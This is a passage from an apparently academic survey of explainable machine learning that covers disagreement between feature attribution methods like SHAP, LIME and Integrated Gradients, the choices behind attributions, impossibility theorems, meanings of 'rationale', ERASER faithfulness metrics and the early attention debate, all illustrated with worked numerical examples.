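In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies (24 elsewhere in the paper). For each pair of methods, they chose the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed most, according to the paper's appendix. Even so, participants judged in 68% of responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

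When participants who saw a disagreement were asked which explanation they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time. Their main reasons were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Checking an explanation against intuition tests its plausibility. The other two reasons concern a method's reputation and don't depend on what the model did.

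Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle them, and two measured how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### Shapley values and LIME

KernelSHAP, the participants' favourite, estimates Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced these in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. In an attribution, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The procedure is:

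1. Decide what the output would be if only some of the features were present. The function that gives this number for every set of features S is the value function, v(S).
2. Put the features in some order and add them one at a time, starting from none.
3. Record how much v changes when each feature arrives.
4. Repeat this for every possible order, and average the changes for each feature.

With two features there are two orders, so the credit for the first is

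½ × [v(first) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(second)]

For d features, the credit for feature i is a sum over all the sets S that leave it out:

credit of i = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, f(x) = x₁ × x₂, and we want to explain its output for (1, 1), counting an absent feature as 0. Either feature alone gives an output of 0, and both together give 1. If we add the features one at a time, the second one added gets credit for the whole 1, so each gets ½ when we average over both orders. The same averaging splits the joint effect of 4 into 2 and 2 for Shanklin and colleagues' invented applicant.

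Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal credit, a feature that never changes the value function v gets none, and the credits for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the credits for each. Advocates of SHAP often cite this uniqueness. But the proof takes v as given, and somebody has to choose it, because most models cannot process an application with the income left out. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard the choice of v as often the most consequential one in a Shapley-based attribution.

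Computing exact Shapley values also requires v for every set of features, and 20 features have more than a million sets. KernelSHAP saves work by sampling some of the sets and fitting a simple formula to the results. LIME works in much the same way. It makes many copies of the case with some features switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs, counting the copies nearest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the attributions. KernelSHAP counts the copies by a formula that makes the fitted weights equal the Shapley values. LIME's usual formula doesn't do this, so the two methods can disagree even if they switch features off in the same way.

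### Two ways to leave a feature out

There are two main ways to define the output when a feature is absent. One is to replace the feature with values from a reference, such as other applicants' records, and average the outputs. The other is to condition on the features that are present, by averaging the outputs over cases that share their values.

The choice can change the attributions even for a very simple model. Let f(x) = x₁, so the model outputs its first input and ignores the second. In the data, both features have a mean of 0 and are always equal, as if a bank had recorded each applicant's income twice, as the difference from the average. We explain the case (1, 1), for which the output is 1. The table gives the value function under replacement with typical records, under conditioning, and under replacement with a single reference applicant also at (1, 1).

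| Features present | Replacement, typical records | Conditioning | Replacement, reference (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credits | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (0, 0) |

The first two columns of values differ only when just the second feature is present. Replacement fills in the first feature from typical records, which average 0, so the output averages 0. Conditioning uses the fact that the features are always equal, so if the second is 1, the first is also 1 and the output is 1. Under replacement, the first feature adds 1 whether it arrives first or second, and the second feature adds nothing. Under conditioning, whichever feature arrives first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½.

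Each pair of credits measures something different. Replacement tests whether the model uses a feature, and the model uses only the first. Conditioning tests whether a feature carries information about the output, and both features do, equally. An attribution also has to specify the reference applicant, as the last column shows. The applicant there doesn't differ from the reference applicant, so there is no difference to divide between the features.

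Researchers disagree about which treatment should be standard. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend replacement for almost all purposes, because conditioning can credit a feature for a mere association. Aas and colleagues prefer conditioning for risk management, because replacement tests the model on cases that never occur. In the example, replacement runs the model on inputs such as (1, 0), although the two features are always equal. This is harmless when the formula is known, but a neural network may give strange outputs on inputs unlike its training data. Slack and colleagues used this weakness to build models that discriminated on real data but not on artificial inputs, so LIME and KernelSHAP produced explanations that did not reveal the discrimination.

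The better choice depends on the question being asked. Suppose a bank's model does not use ethnicity but relies on a postcode that is closely associated with it. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the ethnicity field should use replacement, which will give ethnicity zero credit. Conditioning is more useful for finding out whether the outputs are associated with ethnicity. If a report gives only "the SHAP value for ethnicity", readers cannot tell which question the auditor asked.

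### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that a method's designer or user makes, often without stating them. The examples here are small enough to check by hand.

| Choice | Question it settles | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | For f(x) = x₁ with equal features, replacement gives (1, 0) and conditioning gives (½, ½) |
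| Reference | Compared with what? | For f(x) = x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), the credits are (½, ½) from a reference of (0, 0) but (0, 1) from (1, 0) |
| Path | By what route from the reference to the case? | For the same model and a reference of (0, 0), a straight line gives (½, ½), but changing x₁ first and x₂ second gives (0, 1) |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | For f(x) = x² at x = 1, a line fitted to inputs from 0.9 to 1.1 has a slope of 2, but one fitted from 0 to 3 has a slope of 3 |
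| Conservation rule | What does the method pass back through the network? | In the loan formula, a rule that passes back only positive contributions gives debt no credit |

No single method needs all five. Shapley values depend on the value function, LIME on the perturbation distribution, and Integrated Gradients on the path, which is a straight line from the reference to the case. Integrated Gradients uses a path because the gradient at the case itself can be misleading. In Sarpong and Commey's example, the function is f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with the case at 1 and the reference at 0. The output rises by 0.993 between the two, but the curve has almost levelled off at the case, where the gradient is only 0.034. Judged by that gradient alone, the feature would seem to barely matter. Integrated Gradients adds up the changes along the whole line and attributes the full 0.993 to the feature.

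Methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation follow a conservation rule. They divide the output among the units in the previous layer, then divide each unit's share in the same way until they reach the inputs. The rule keeps the total constant from layer to layer, but designers can choose how to split it.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. This is a useful warning against treating every disagreement as a sign of a faulty model, but it is too strong. Two methods that shared every choice would usually compute the same numbers, so most of their remaining disagreements would be approximation errors. People can also learn from a disagreement between methods that make different choices, if they know what the choices were. For example, someone who sees (1, 0) from replacement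 and (½, ½) from conditioning can infer that the model relies on the first feature and that the second carries the same information.

Their practical advice is easier to accept. Before deciding that two methods really disagree, a researcher should check that both explain the same output and use the same units, such as pixels or image regions. The researcher should then compare value functions and references, and then find out how much of the difference is approximation error. Their survey includes a checklist for reporting these choices.

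### How much of the disagreement comes from the reference

Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that the choice of reference explains most of the disagreement. They repeated the comparison on the defendants and found the same conflicting rankings. But when they compared one feature at a time across defendants, the attributions from most methods rose and fell together, with plain gradients the exception.

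Their explanation is that a new reference often shifts all of a feature's attributions by about the same amount. In one of their simulations, a network learned to add up the effects of four features, one of which averaged 2. When that feature's value is 2, a reference of zero gives it a credit of about 2, and a reference equal to the average gives it about 0. Changing the reference can therefore move the feature from the top of the ranking to the bottom, even though the model and the case stay the same.

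Koenen and Wright then trained networks on artificial data, so that they knew each feature's true contribution to each case, and repeated each experiment at least 200 times. When they rescaled the numerical features to have an average of zero, most of the methods came close to the true contributions and to one another. This fits their explanation, because after rescaling, using zero as the reference value, or baseline, is the same as using the average. They conclude that "the disagreement is mainly caused by different baselines".

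The simulations are good evidence that references can cause a great deal of disagreement, but they could not have revealed much about some of the other causes. The features were independent, so replacement and conditioning would have given the same Shapley values. Their effects were also additive, so the path made no difference. Real data usually have correlated features, and networks can learn interactions between them. The comparison on the defendants suggests that references matter there too, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement they cause.

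The methods also differed in how well they did the same task. Gradient × Input is meant to measure the same contributions as competing methods, but it became much less accurate when a feature's effect was nonlinear. Plain gradients estimated contributions to individual cases poorly, but they separated the relevant features from the rest almost perfectly when only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome and their effects were linear. A benchmark that tests individual contributions would therefore rank the methods differently from one that tests whether they identify the relevant features.

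One response is to train the model so that the methods agree more. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a training penalty for disagreement between Gradient and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME put in the same order rose from 56% to 79%, although neither method was part of the penalty. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The researchers suspect that the penalty makes the model more like a linear one, and they acknowledge that agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable. The procedure also cannot show which method was right about the original model, because it replaces that model with another.

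### Instability within one method

Stating every choice behind an attribution score makes its meaning clear, but the score may still be unstable. LIME and KernelSHAP usually rely on random samples, so two runs on the same prediction can rank the features differently. Using more samples reduces this problem.

An attribution can jump between nearly identical inputs. Suppose a model outputs the larger of its two inputs. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (0.99, 1.00) it is (0, 1). The output is 1.00 both times, but all the credit has moved to the other feature. Common neural networks are made of many flat pieces joined at edges, and their gradients jump at those edges in the same way. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks in which Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues made tiny changes to an input that left the prediction nearly the same but greatly altered the attribution.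 Averaging over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, makes the jumps less sharp, but the result describes the model's behaviour over a wider area.

Retraining a model can also change its attributions. In the example with two copies of the same income, the models f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ give identical outputs for every real applicant, so they are equally accurate and training could produce either one. Replacement gives attributions of (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. Conditioning gives (½, ½) for both, because it depends only on how outputs and features are related in the data.

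Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study this problem for rankings of features' overall importance across a dataset. They prove that when equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, remain stable under retraining, and order every pair of features. A ranking faithful to both models would have to reverse the two features when the model changes, so it would not be stable. Keeping both properties requires leaving the pair unranked. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that no longer differ clearly.

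The theorem doesn't imply that an attribution for one fixed model is wrong. If a bank uses a single model to refuse a loan, the applicant needs to know about that model, and an attribution averaged over 25 others might describe none of them well. But if the bank retrains its model with a different random seed, the main reason in the applicant's letter could change from income to debt-to-income ratio, even if the data and the decision stay the same.

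### What exact attributions still cannot tell anyone

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The limit applies even when attributions are exact and every choice is public. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference. It is linear if, roughly, its credits for a sum of models are the sums of its credits for each model.

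The theorem is about using such credits to infer how the model behaves near the case, for instance whether raising a feature would raise the output. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, no rule for inferring this from the credits alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

An example with one feature shows how this can happen. Let the reference be 0 and the case be 1, and compare two models:

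f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The models f and g both output 0 at the reference and 1 at the case, so any complete method must give the feature a credit of 1 in both. But at the case, a small increase in the feature raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. Someone who sees only the credit cannot tell whether the model is f or g. Completeness alone causes this problem when there is one feature. The theorem also uses linearity to cover models with many features.

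The result is about guarantees over a whole class of models, so credits may still be informative about a particular model, such as the bank's formula, whose effects are known to be linear. The result also doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete. The gradients of f and g at the case are +1 and −1, so they give the right answer for a small enough change. This is the reverse of the example with the levelled-off curve, where the gradient missed nearly all of the feature's contribution and Integrated Gradients captured it.

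Summaries of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem often misstate it. Caraker and colleagues write that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but the theorem is about methods that have both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and infer that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But the theorem would hold even if only one attribution method existed, so it does not show that methods must disagree.

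They recommend specifying the task and then querying the model repeatedly, which doesn't require computing an attribution. To find out whether a higher income would help the refused applicant, the bank can rerun the application with incomes of $41,000, $42,000 and so on until the score reaches the pass mark.

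## What counts as a rationale

Researchers use "rationale" for highlighted input words, a passage that a person marked, a sentence that a separate program wrote, and the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, a survey built around 33 articles, Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) treat "rationalization" as interchangeable with "explanation" or "justification". They write that people can understand the reasoning behind a prediction simply by reading the rationale, but whether that is true depends on how the rationale was produced.

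### Five senses of the word

In language processing, the term "rationale" goes back to *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). The researchers wanted to train a classifier on fewer examples, not to explain one. An annotator highlighted the phrases that supported each film review's label, positive or negative. The researchers deleted highlighted phrases to make altered copies of the review, and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. At the largest training size, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

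A rationale in this sense records how one person reads a text, so rationales for the same text can differ. Zaidan and colleagues compared four annotators, of whom the most thorough marked an average of 11.4 phrases per review and the least thorough 5.0. In four cases, one annotator marked a phrase as a reason to call a review positive, and another marked part of the same phrase as a reason to call the review negative. One of these phrases began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

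Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, defined a rationale as a short, coherent selection of input words that on its own produces nearly the same prediction as the full text. This technical definition needs no annotator. If a system predicts five stars for a beer's appearance, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They concede that what counts as a rationale may be ambiguous, so they tested the system on reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by the aspect it discussed. For appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance. This is good evidence that the selections were on topic, but a sentence about a beer's colour can also contain words irrelevant to the rating.

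In *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), a rationale is instead an explanation of a program's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". The program plays Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, turned the remarks into rules for generating sentences, and trained a second network on those sentences to translate a position and a move into words. They state that the result need not reflect the program's real decision process, although it must give some insight into what the program is doing. The network's accuracy, measured by whether its sentence suited the situation in the game, was 69% to 80% depending on the map. The network's input was only the board before and after the move, not the calculations behind it, so two programs that made the same move for different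 reasons would get the same sentence.

In a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained the network on players' own words. They also replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the older word suggests making excuses. One version of the generator received a 7 × 7 window around the frog, which is roughly what a game-playing program needs to play well. The other received the whole board and wrote more detailed rationales. Participants preferred the detailed rationales when the context allowed, even though they could mention a log outside the window of the program they were describing.

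Some rationales cannot be selected from the input because the input lacks a step in the reasoning. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) includes a question that asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A human-written rationale adds the missing step, that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Such a rationale may still not be sufficient to predict the answer. On one version of the dataset this example comes from, a model that saw only the human-written rationale and the answer choices was right 69% of the time, compared with 81% for a model that also saw the question.

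Wiegreffe and colleagues studied models that produce an answer and a free-text rationale together. Such a model could learn the two tasks separately, and might then write fluent rationales unrelated to its answers. To test for a connection, they added increasing noise to the input and found that answers and rationales broke down at about the same level. They also found that retraining the model without the words that had mattered most for either output made the other worse. They describe this kind of association as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The noise test in particular is weak evidence, because heavy noise could ruin both outputs even if the model computed them separately.

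A chain of thought counts as a rationale when the model writes it before answering. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer a housing survey in the role of a described resident. When the models had to give a brief explanation first, 20.6% to 35.3% of their answers differed from those they gave without one, depending on the model. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the models' answers vary from run to run. If the rest are real, asking for this kind of rationale can change the decision it is supposed to explain. Whether the rationale faithfully describes how the model reached its answer has to be tested separately.

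| Sense | Who or what produces it | What it has to do | Does it reflect how the model reached its output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passage | A human annotator | Support the label | No, it comes from a person |
| Short sufficient span | A selector inside the system | Be short and enough for the prediction | In part, because the predictor gets nothing else |
| Human-like account | A separate text generator | Resemble what a person would say | It need not |
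| Free text with a prediction | The predicting model | Fill in the reasoning behind the answer | Unknown without tests |
| Chain of thought | A language model, before it answers | Lead to the answer | Unknown without tests, but it can affect the answer |

### How extract-then-predict systems work

The short sufficient span comes with the strongest promise of faithfulness, because the system that produces it uses it to make the prediction. Lei and colleagues built theirs from two networks. A generator reads the whole text and selects some of the words, and an encoder predicts the rating from the selected words alone. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a single cost:

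cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch occurs wherever a selected word is next to an unselected one. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and coherence matter. In a ten-word review, selecting words 3 to 6 gives four words and two switches. Selecting words 3, 5, 7 and 9 also gives four words but eight switches, so its total loss is higher if the prediction is equally good. The generator is trained without labels showing which words are right.

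Networks learn through small adjustments, but a word is either in or out. Lei and colleagues deal with this by sampling selections at random and making the ones with low costs more likely. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that the results varied a great deal from run to run and depended heavily on the settings. Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

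1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Score the words of each text by how much they matter to that classifier, and keep the highest-scoring ones, such as the top 20%.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept words only, and use its output as the prediction.

With 30% of each film review, the best version scored 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. On single sentences, with 20% of the words, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the full text. The scoring method in step 2 doesn't have to be faithful, because the new classifier sees only the words that method picks out. Even if the first classifier ignored those words, the new one bases its prediction on them. But this also means that FRESH explains the new classifier, not the original.

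### What the guarantee covers

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "certification of exclusion" for the promise that an unselected word made no contribution to the prediction. This holds for the network that makes the prediction but not for the whole system, since the selector read every word.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of an invented review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was only disappointed that it was so short. Suppose the selector, which chooses the words the predictor receives, has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews and that people don't cite the word as a reason. It passes on only "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have made the output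 positive, so "Iran" decided the outcome even though the predictor never received it.

A selector can also pass on information that readers would never look for. It might select words near the start of a text for one class and near the end for another, so that the predictor can use their position and ignore their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether it was possible in practice, they trained a separate model to predict a system's decision from the positions of the selected words, without seeing the words themselves. On film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, the model's accuracy was 69% for Lei and colleagues' design and 54% for FRESH. They note that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the pattern. Reviewers may tend to put praise and complaints in different places.

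In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a system correctly predicted that a review of a beer's appearance was positive, and its entire rationale was a full stop. They admit they picked the example for effect, but they also ran an experiment in which they had a generator select 10% of each review at random and trained a predictor on the selections. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts was only about 58% accurate on the same selections, so they contained little real information about the beer. The first predictor had learned accidental patterns that did not carry over well to new reviews. The experiment is good evidence that a predictor can fit meaningless selections, but weaker evidence about ordinary systems, in which the generator does not select at random.

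Liu and colleagues regard a rationale as an account of how texts and labels are related in the data, rather than of one model's output. The full stop accurately shows what the predictor received, but it is wrong by their standard because full stops don't indicate good beer. To fix this, they add a third network that searches for selections that push the predictor towards a wrong class, and they train the predictor to treat those selections as uninformative.

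Jacovi and Goldberg think the underlying problem is what people take highlighted words to mean. Some readers will take them as a summary that someone made before deciding, containing everything the decision used. Others will take them as evidence that someone picked out afterwards to support the decision. Extract-then-predict systems guarantee neither, because the selector's choice of words may already have determined the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg propose predicting from the full text first, then selecting some words and checking that the same model makes the same prediction from those words alone. The words are then certain to support the decision, and accuracy doesn't suffer, but the highlight may leave out some of the evidence. For the film about Iran, such a system could still highlight "disappointed" if that word was enough for a negative prediction, and a reader would still not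 find out about the role of "Iran".

Sufficiency is also fairly easy to achieve. Jain and colleagues showed people excerpts from film reviews and asked whether each review was positive. People were right 99% of the time with passages that annotators had marked and 92% with continuous passages from FRESH, but also 84% with continuous passages chosen at random. Many different parts of a review can be enough to classify it, so a sufficient passage isn't necessarily the reason for the classification.

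### The ERASER measures

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put together a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that supported each answer. It has become a common source of measures for rationales. Two of them are meant to capture faithfulness:

comprehensiveness = P(full input) − P(input with the rationale removed)

sufficiency = P(full input) − P(rationale alone)

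P is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full input. A high comprehensiveness score is good because removing the words that mattered should make the model less confident. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because the right words alone should keep the model nearly as confident.

The benchmark also measures agreement with people. Precision is the share of the rationale's words that people marked, recall is the share of the marked words that the rationale includes, and token F1 combines the two:

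token F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model reads "From the studio behind Toy Story comes a warm, funny and beautifully drawn film" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.90. The model relies mostly on the name of an earlier hit, Toy Story. One explanation method highlights "studio behind Toy Story", and another highlights "funny and beautifully drawn". A human annotator has marked "warm, funny and beautifully drawn".

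| | "studio behind Toy Story" | "funny and beautifully drawn" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, full input | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability, rationale removed | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Probability, rationale alone | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Token F1 (higher is better) | 0 | 0.89 |

The second method's four words are all among the five that the annotator marked, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. It scores much higher than the first method on agreement with people, but much lower on both measures of faithfulness. If a paper reported only F1, the second method would look better, even though its four words don't show that the model depends on the studio.

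Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree. Suppose a review contains the word "superb" twice, and either occurrence is enough for a confident prediction. If the rationale highlights only one of them, the probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.88 whether we remove that word or keep nothing else. Both scores are then 0.02, which is good for sufficiency, where lower is better, but poor for comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

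The ranking also reverses in DeYoung and colleagues' own results. They took one model per dataset and scored its words in several ways, including LIME and attention, the weights the model uses to combine information from different words. Their measure of agreement with people is high when the words people marked rank near the top. They averaged comprehensiveness over removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On film reviews, attention scored higher than LIME on agreement (0.417 to 0.280) but lower on comprehensiveness (0.129 to 0.187). LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, while attention agreed better with people on five of them. On a set of commonsense questions, even random scores agreed with people better than LIME did (0.594 to 0.544), although LIME's comprehensiveness was about three times that of the random scores.

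The benchmark scores the highlights of extract-then-predict systems only on agreement with people's, because DeYoung and colleagues treat those systems as faithful by construction. But that agreement can come largely from training. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' design to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with and without human-marked passages. The marks raised token F1, which measures agreement with people's highlights, from 0.379 to 0.692, but raised task performance only from 0.903 to 0.917.

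DeYoung and colleagues decline to favour any one measure, and call their table of scores a "results board" rather than a leaderboard. By contrast, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, trained models for task performance, faithfulness and similarity to human marks at once, and merged the three into a single score. Their best version beat the strongest competitors on that score by an average of 32.9%. A single score may be convenient for someone who has to pick one method, but it doesn't show whether a gain came from faithfulness or from a closer resemblance to human marks. In the film example, those two criteria favour opposite methods.

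### The reason that moved and the reason that would justify

Philosophers distinguish the reason someone acted from a reason that would justify the act. For example, a loan officer might refuse an application because she dislikes the applicant's accent. If the applicant also has large debts, the debts might justify the refusal, but they aren't why she refused, and she would have refused without them.

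A model has no motives, so the closest thing to its reason for an output is whatever affected that output. Comprehensiveness is meant to measure this. Token F1 is closer to measuring justification, since it compares the highlighted words with words that a person considers good grounds for the answer. In the film example, the studio's name affected the model's output, while the praise would justify the label. A developer needs to know about the studio's name, but someone deciding whether to see the film cares about the praise.

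The human marks mix the two kinds of reason. Zaidan and colleagues introduce rationales as phrases that "significantly influenced" an annotator's judgment, meaning reasons that moved her, but their instructions asked annotators to "justify why a review is positive or negative". For the training data, the annotator marked phrases that supported existing labels, so she made no judgment that the phrases could have influenced. People may also be unable to report what moved them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues as evidence that people can give convincing reasons for a choice even when someone has secretly switched the outcome. A high F1 score is therefore best read as agreement about what justifies a label.

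Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "rationale", as a name for highlighted words, covers several concepts, and that "rationalization" implies the system selected the words with a human-like intention, which it may not have. They recommend "highlights" instead, which leaves open what the words are for.

### Prediction, rationale generation and explanation

Researchers who use language models to study people can also confuse three claims, which Wang separates. *Decision prediction* means the model captures patterns in what people choose, and the evidence is its accuracy on unseen choices. *Rationale generation* means it produces coherent and plausible accounts of those choices, and the evidence is readers' ratings. *Decision explanation* means there are good grounds for thinking an account identifies what produced or shaped the choice. In all three cases, a person makes the decision and the language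 model produces the account, whereas most explainability research is about a model's own output.

This means a chain of thought might also be unfaithful by being wrong about the person, even if it describes the language model's computation accurately. Interpretability tools can help with errors about the computation, but addressing errors about the person requires evidence about people.

Suppose a language model correctly predicts that someone will refuse a coin toss that would win $110 or lose $100, and attributes the refusal to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A general dislike of risk would also explain the refusal, so neither the correct prediction nor the quality of the model's prose shows that loss aversion was the reason. To test this, a researcher could offer a choice between a sure $100 and a coin toss that pays $210 or nothing. The gap between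 the toss's outcomes is the same, but nobody can lose money. If people who refused the original toss tend to accept this one, loss aversion becomes more likely, and if they still refuse, a general dislike of risk fits better.

Wang asks researchers who claim to have an explanation to say what it is supposed to identify, such as sensitivity to losses, and to compare the model with weaker alternatives. One alternative is a program that sees the choice and then writes a psychologically informed reason for it. If that program's text would pass the same evaluation, then passing shows only that the model can generate rationales. Researchers should limit any explanation that survives these comparisons to the task and population they tested.

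Among human respondents to the housing survey, moving a proposed affordable-housing development from two miles away to an eighth of a mile away reduced support by 0.285 points more among homeowners than among renters, on a four-point scale. Cai and colleagues found that one language model produced a similar difference, 0.242 points. But it understated the difference among Republicans, exaggerated it among Independents, and gave answers that varied far less than people's did. Changing the order of the questions shifted its estimate by 0.367 points, more than the whole effect. An account of homeowners' motives based on the model's close average would be poorly supported, even if it sounded sensible.

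Some researchers would object that accurate prediction and a plausible rationale are together enough to count as an explanation. Wang replies that a system that predicted well and then produced a plausible story would meet that standard without identifying the source of any decision. This reply seems right if the aim is to learn why people choose as they do, but it matters less if the aim is only to forecast their choices, which Wang is willing to credit models for doing.

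### The case for plausible but unfaithful rationales

The main argument for rationales that need not be faithful is that they communicate well. Ehsan and colleagues point out that people often lack full access to the reasons for their own behaviour and make up plausible ones when pressed, but that listeners still accept these as some insight into another mind. A program that generates similar rationales is easy for non-experts to follow. It can also respond immediately, which helps someone working alongside a robot in a search and rescue mission. The researchers suggest adding other kinds of explanation when a user needs something more accurate. Whether such rationales make people trust a system more is a separate question that requires experiments.

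Jacovi and Goldberg object that plausibility does not serve the person asking for an explanation, who wants to understand the model's decision process, not to be persuaded that its output is correct. A persuasive rationale makes a wrong output harder to notice, so they regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem. Comparing models with people is not much of a defence either. According to Wang, psychologists treat people's reports about their own minds as data that needs checking, and there is no reason to be more lenient with language models.

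The objection is strongest when users act on the rationale as if it were true. In Frogger, a person who reads that the frog moved left to reach a log may expect it to go for logs in future. If the program was actually avoiding the edge of the screen, that expectation will sometimes be wrong. In a rescue mission, a similar mistake could be serious. Telling users that the text is only a reason a human would be likely to give would reduce the danger, but it would also make the rationale less appealing.

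Plausible rationales are easier to defend as a source of hypotheses, because a hypothesis doesn't have to be true to be worth testing. Wang credits language models with proposing mechanisms that researchers can investigate. Even the bank's misleading letter, which told the applicant that their income was too low for the amount requested, could be useful to an analyst, who could test that reason by rerunning the application with a different amount. The applicant has only the letter, and might act on it by asking for a smaller loan.

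## How tests of faithfulness give different verdicts

Researchers rarely know how a neural network reached its output, so they test the faithfulness of an explanation indirectly, by checking whether it has a property that a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests to three assumptions, and examples from earlier sections show how each can fail.

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. But when two inputs are always equal, f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ give the same outputs, and an attribution is right to credit a different input in each.
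- **The prediction assumption:** on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A faithful explanation should then not jump between nearly identical cases. But a model that outputs the larger of two inputs really does switch from one to the other when they cross.
- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Researchers can then test a heatmap by deleting the parts it ranks highest, which is the idea behind comprehensiveness. But if a review contains "superb" twice and either occurrence is enough, deleting one of them changes almost nothing.

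A correct explanation can therefore fail any of these tests. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumptions that researchers rely on, but do not endorse them. They also object to treating faithfulness as pass or fail, because an explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs, but they leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

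### The dispute over attention

The best-known argument about these tests is about attention. In the text classifiers researchers studied in 2019, an encoder turned each word into a list of numbers, and an attention component gave each word a weight. The weights added up to 1, and the model made its prediction from the weighted average of these lists. A heatmap of the weights looked like an explanation of the prediction, and many papers presented it as one.

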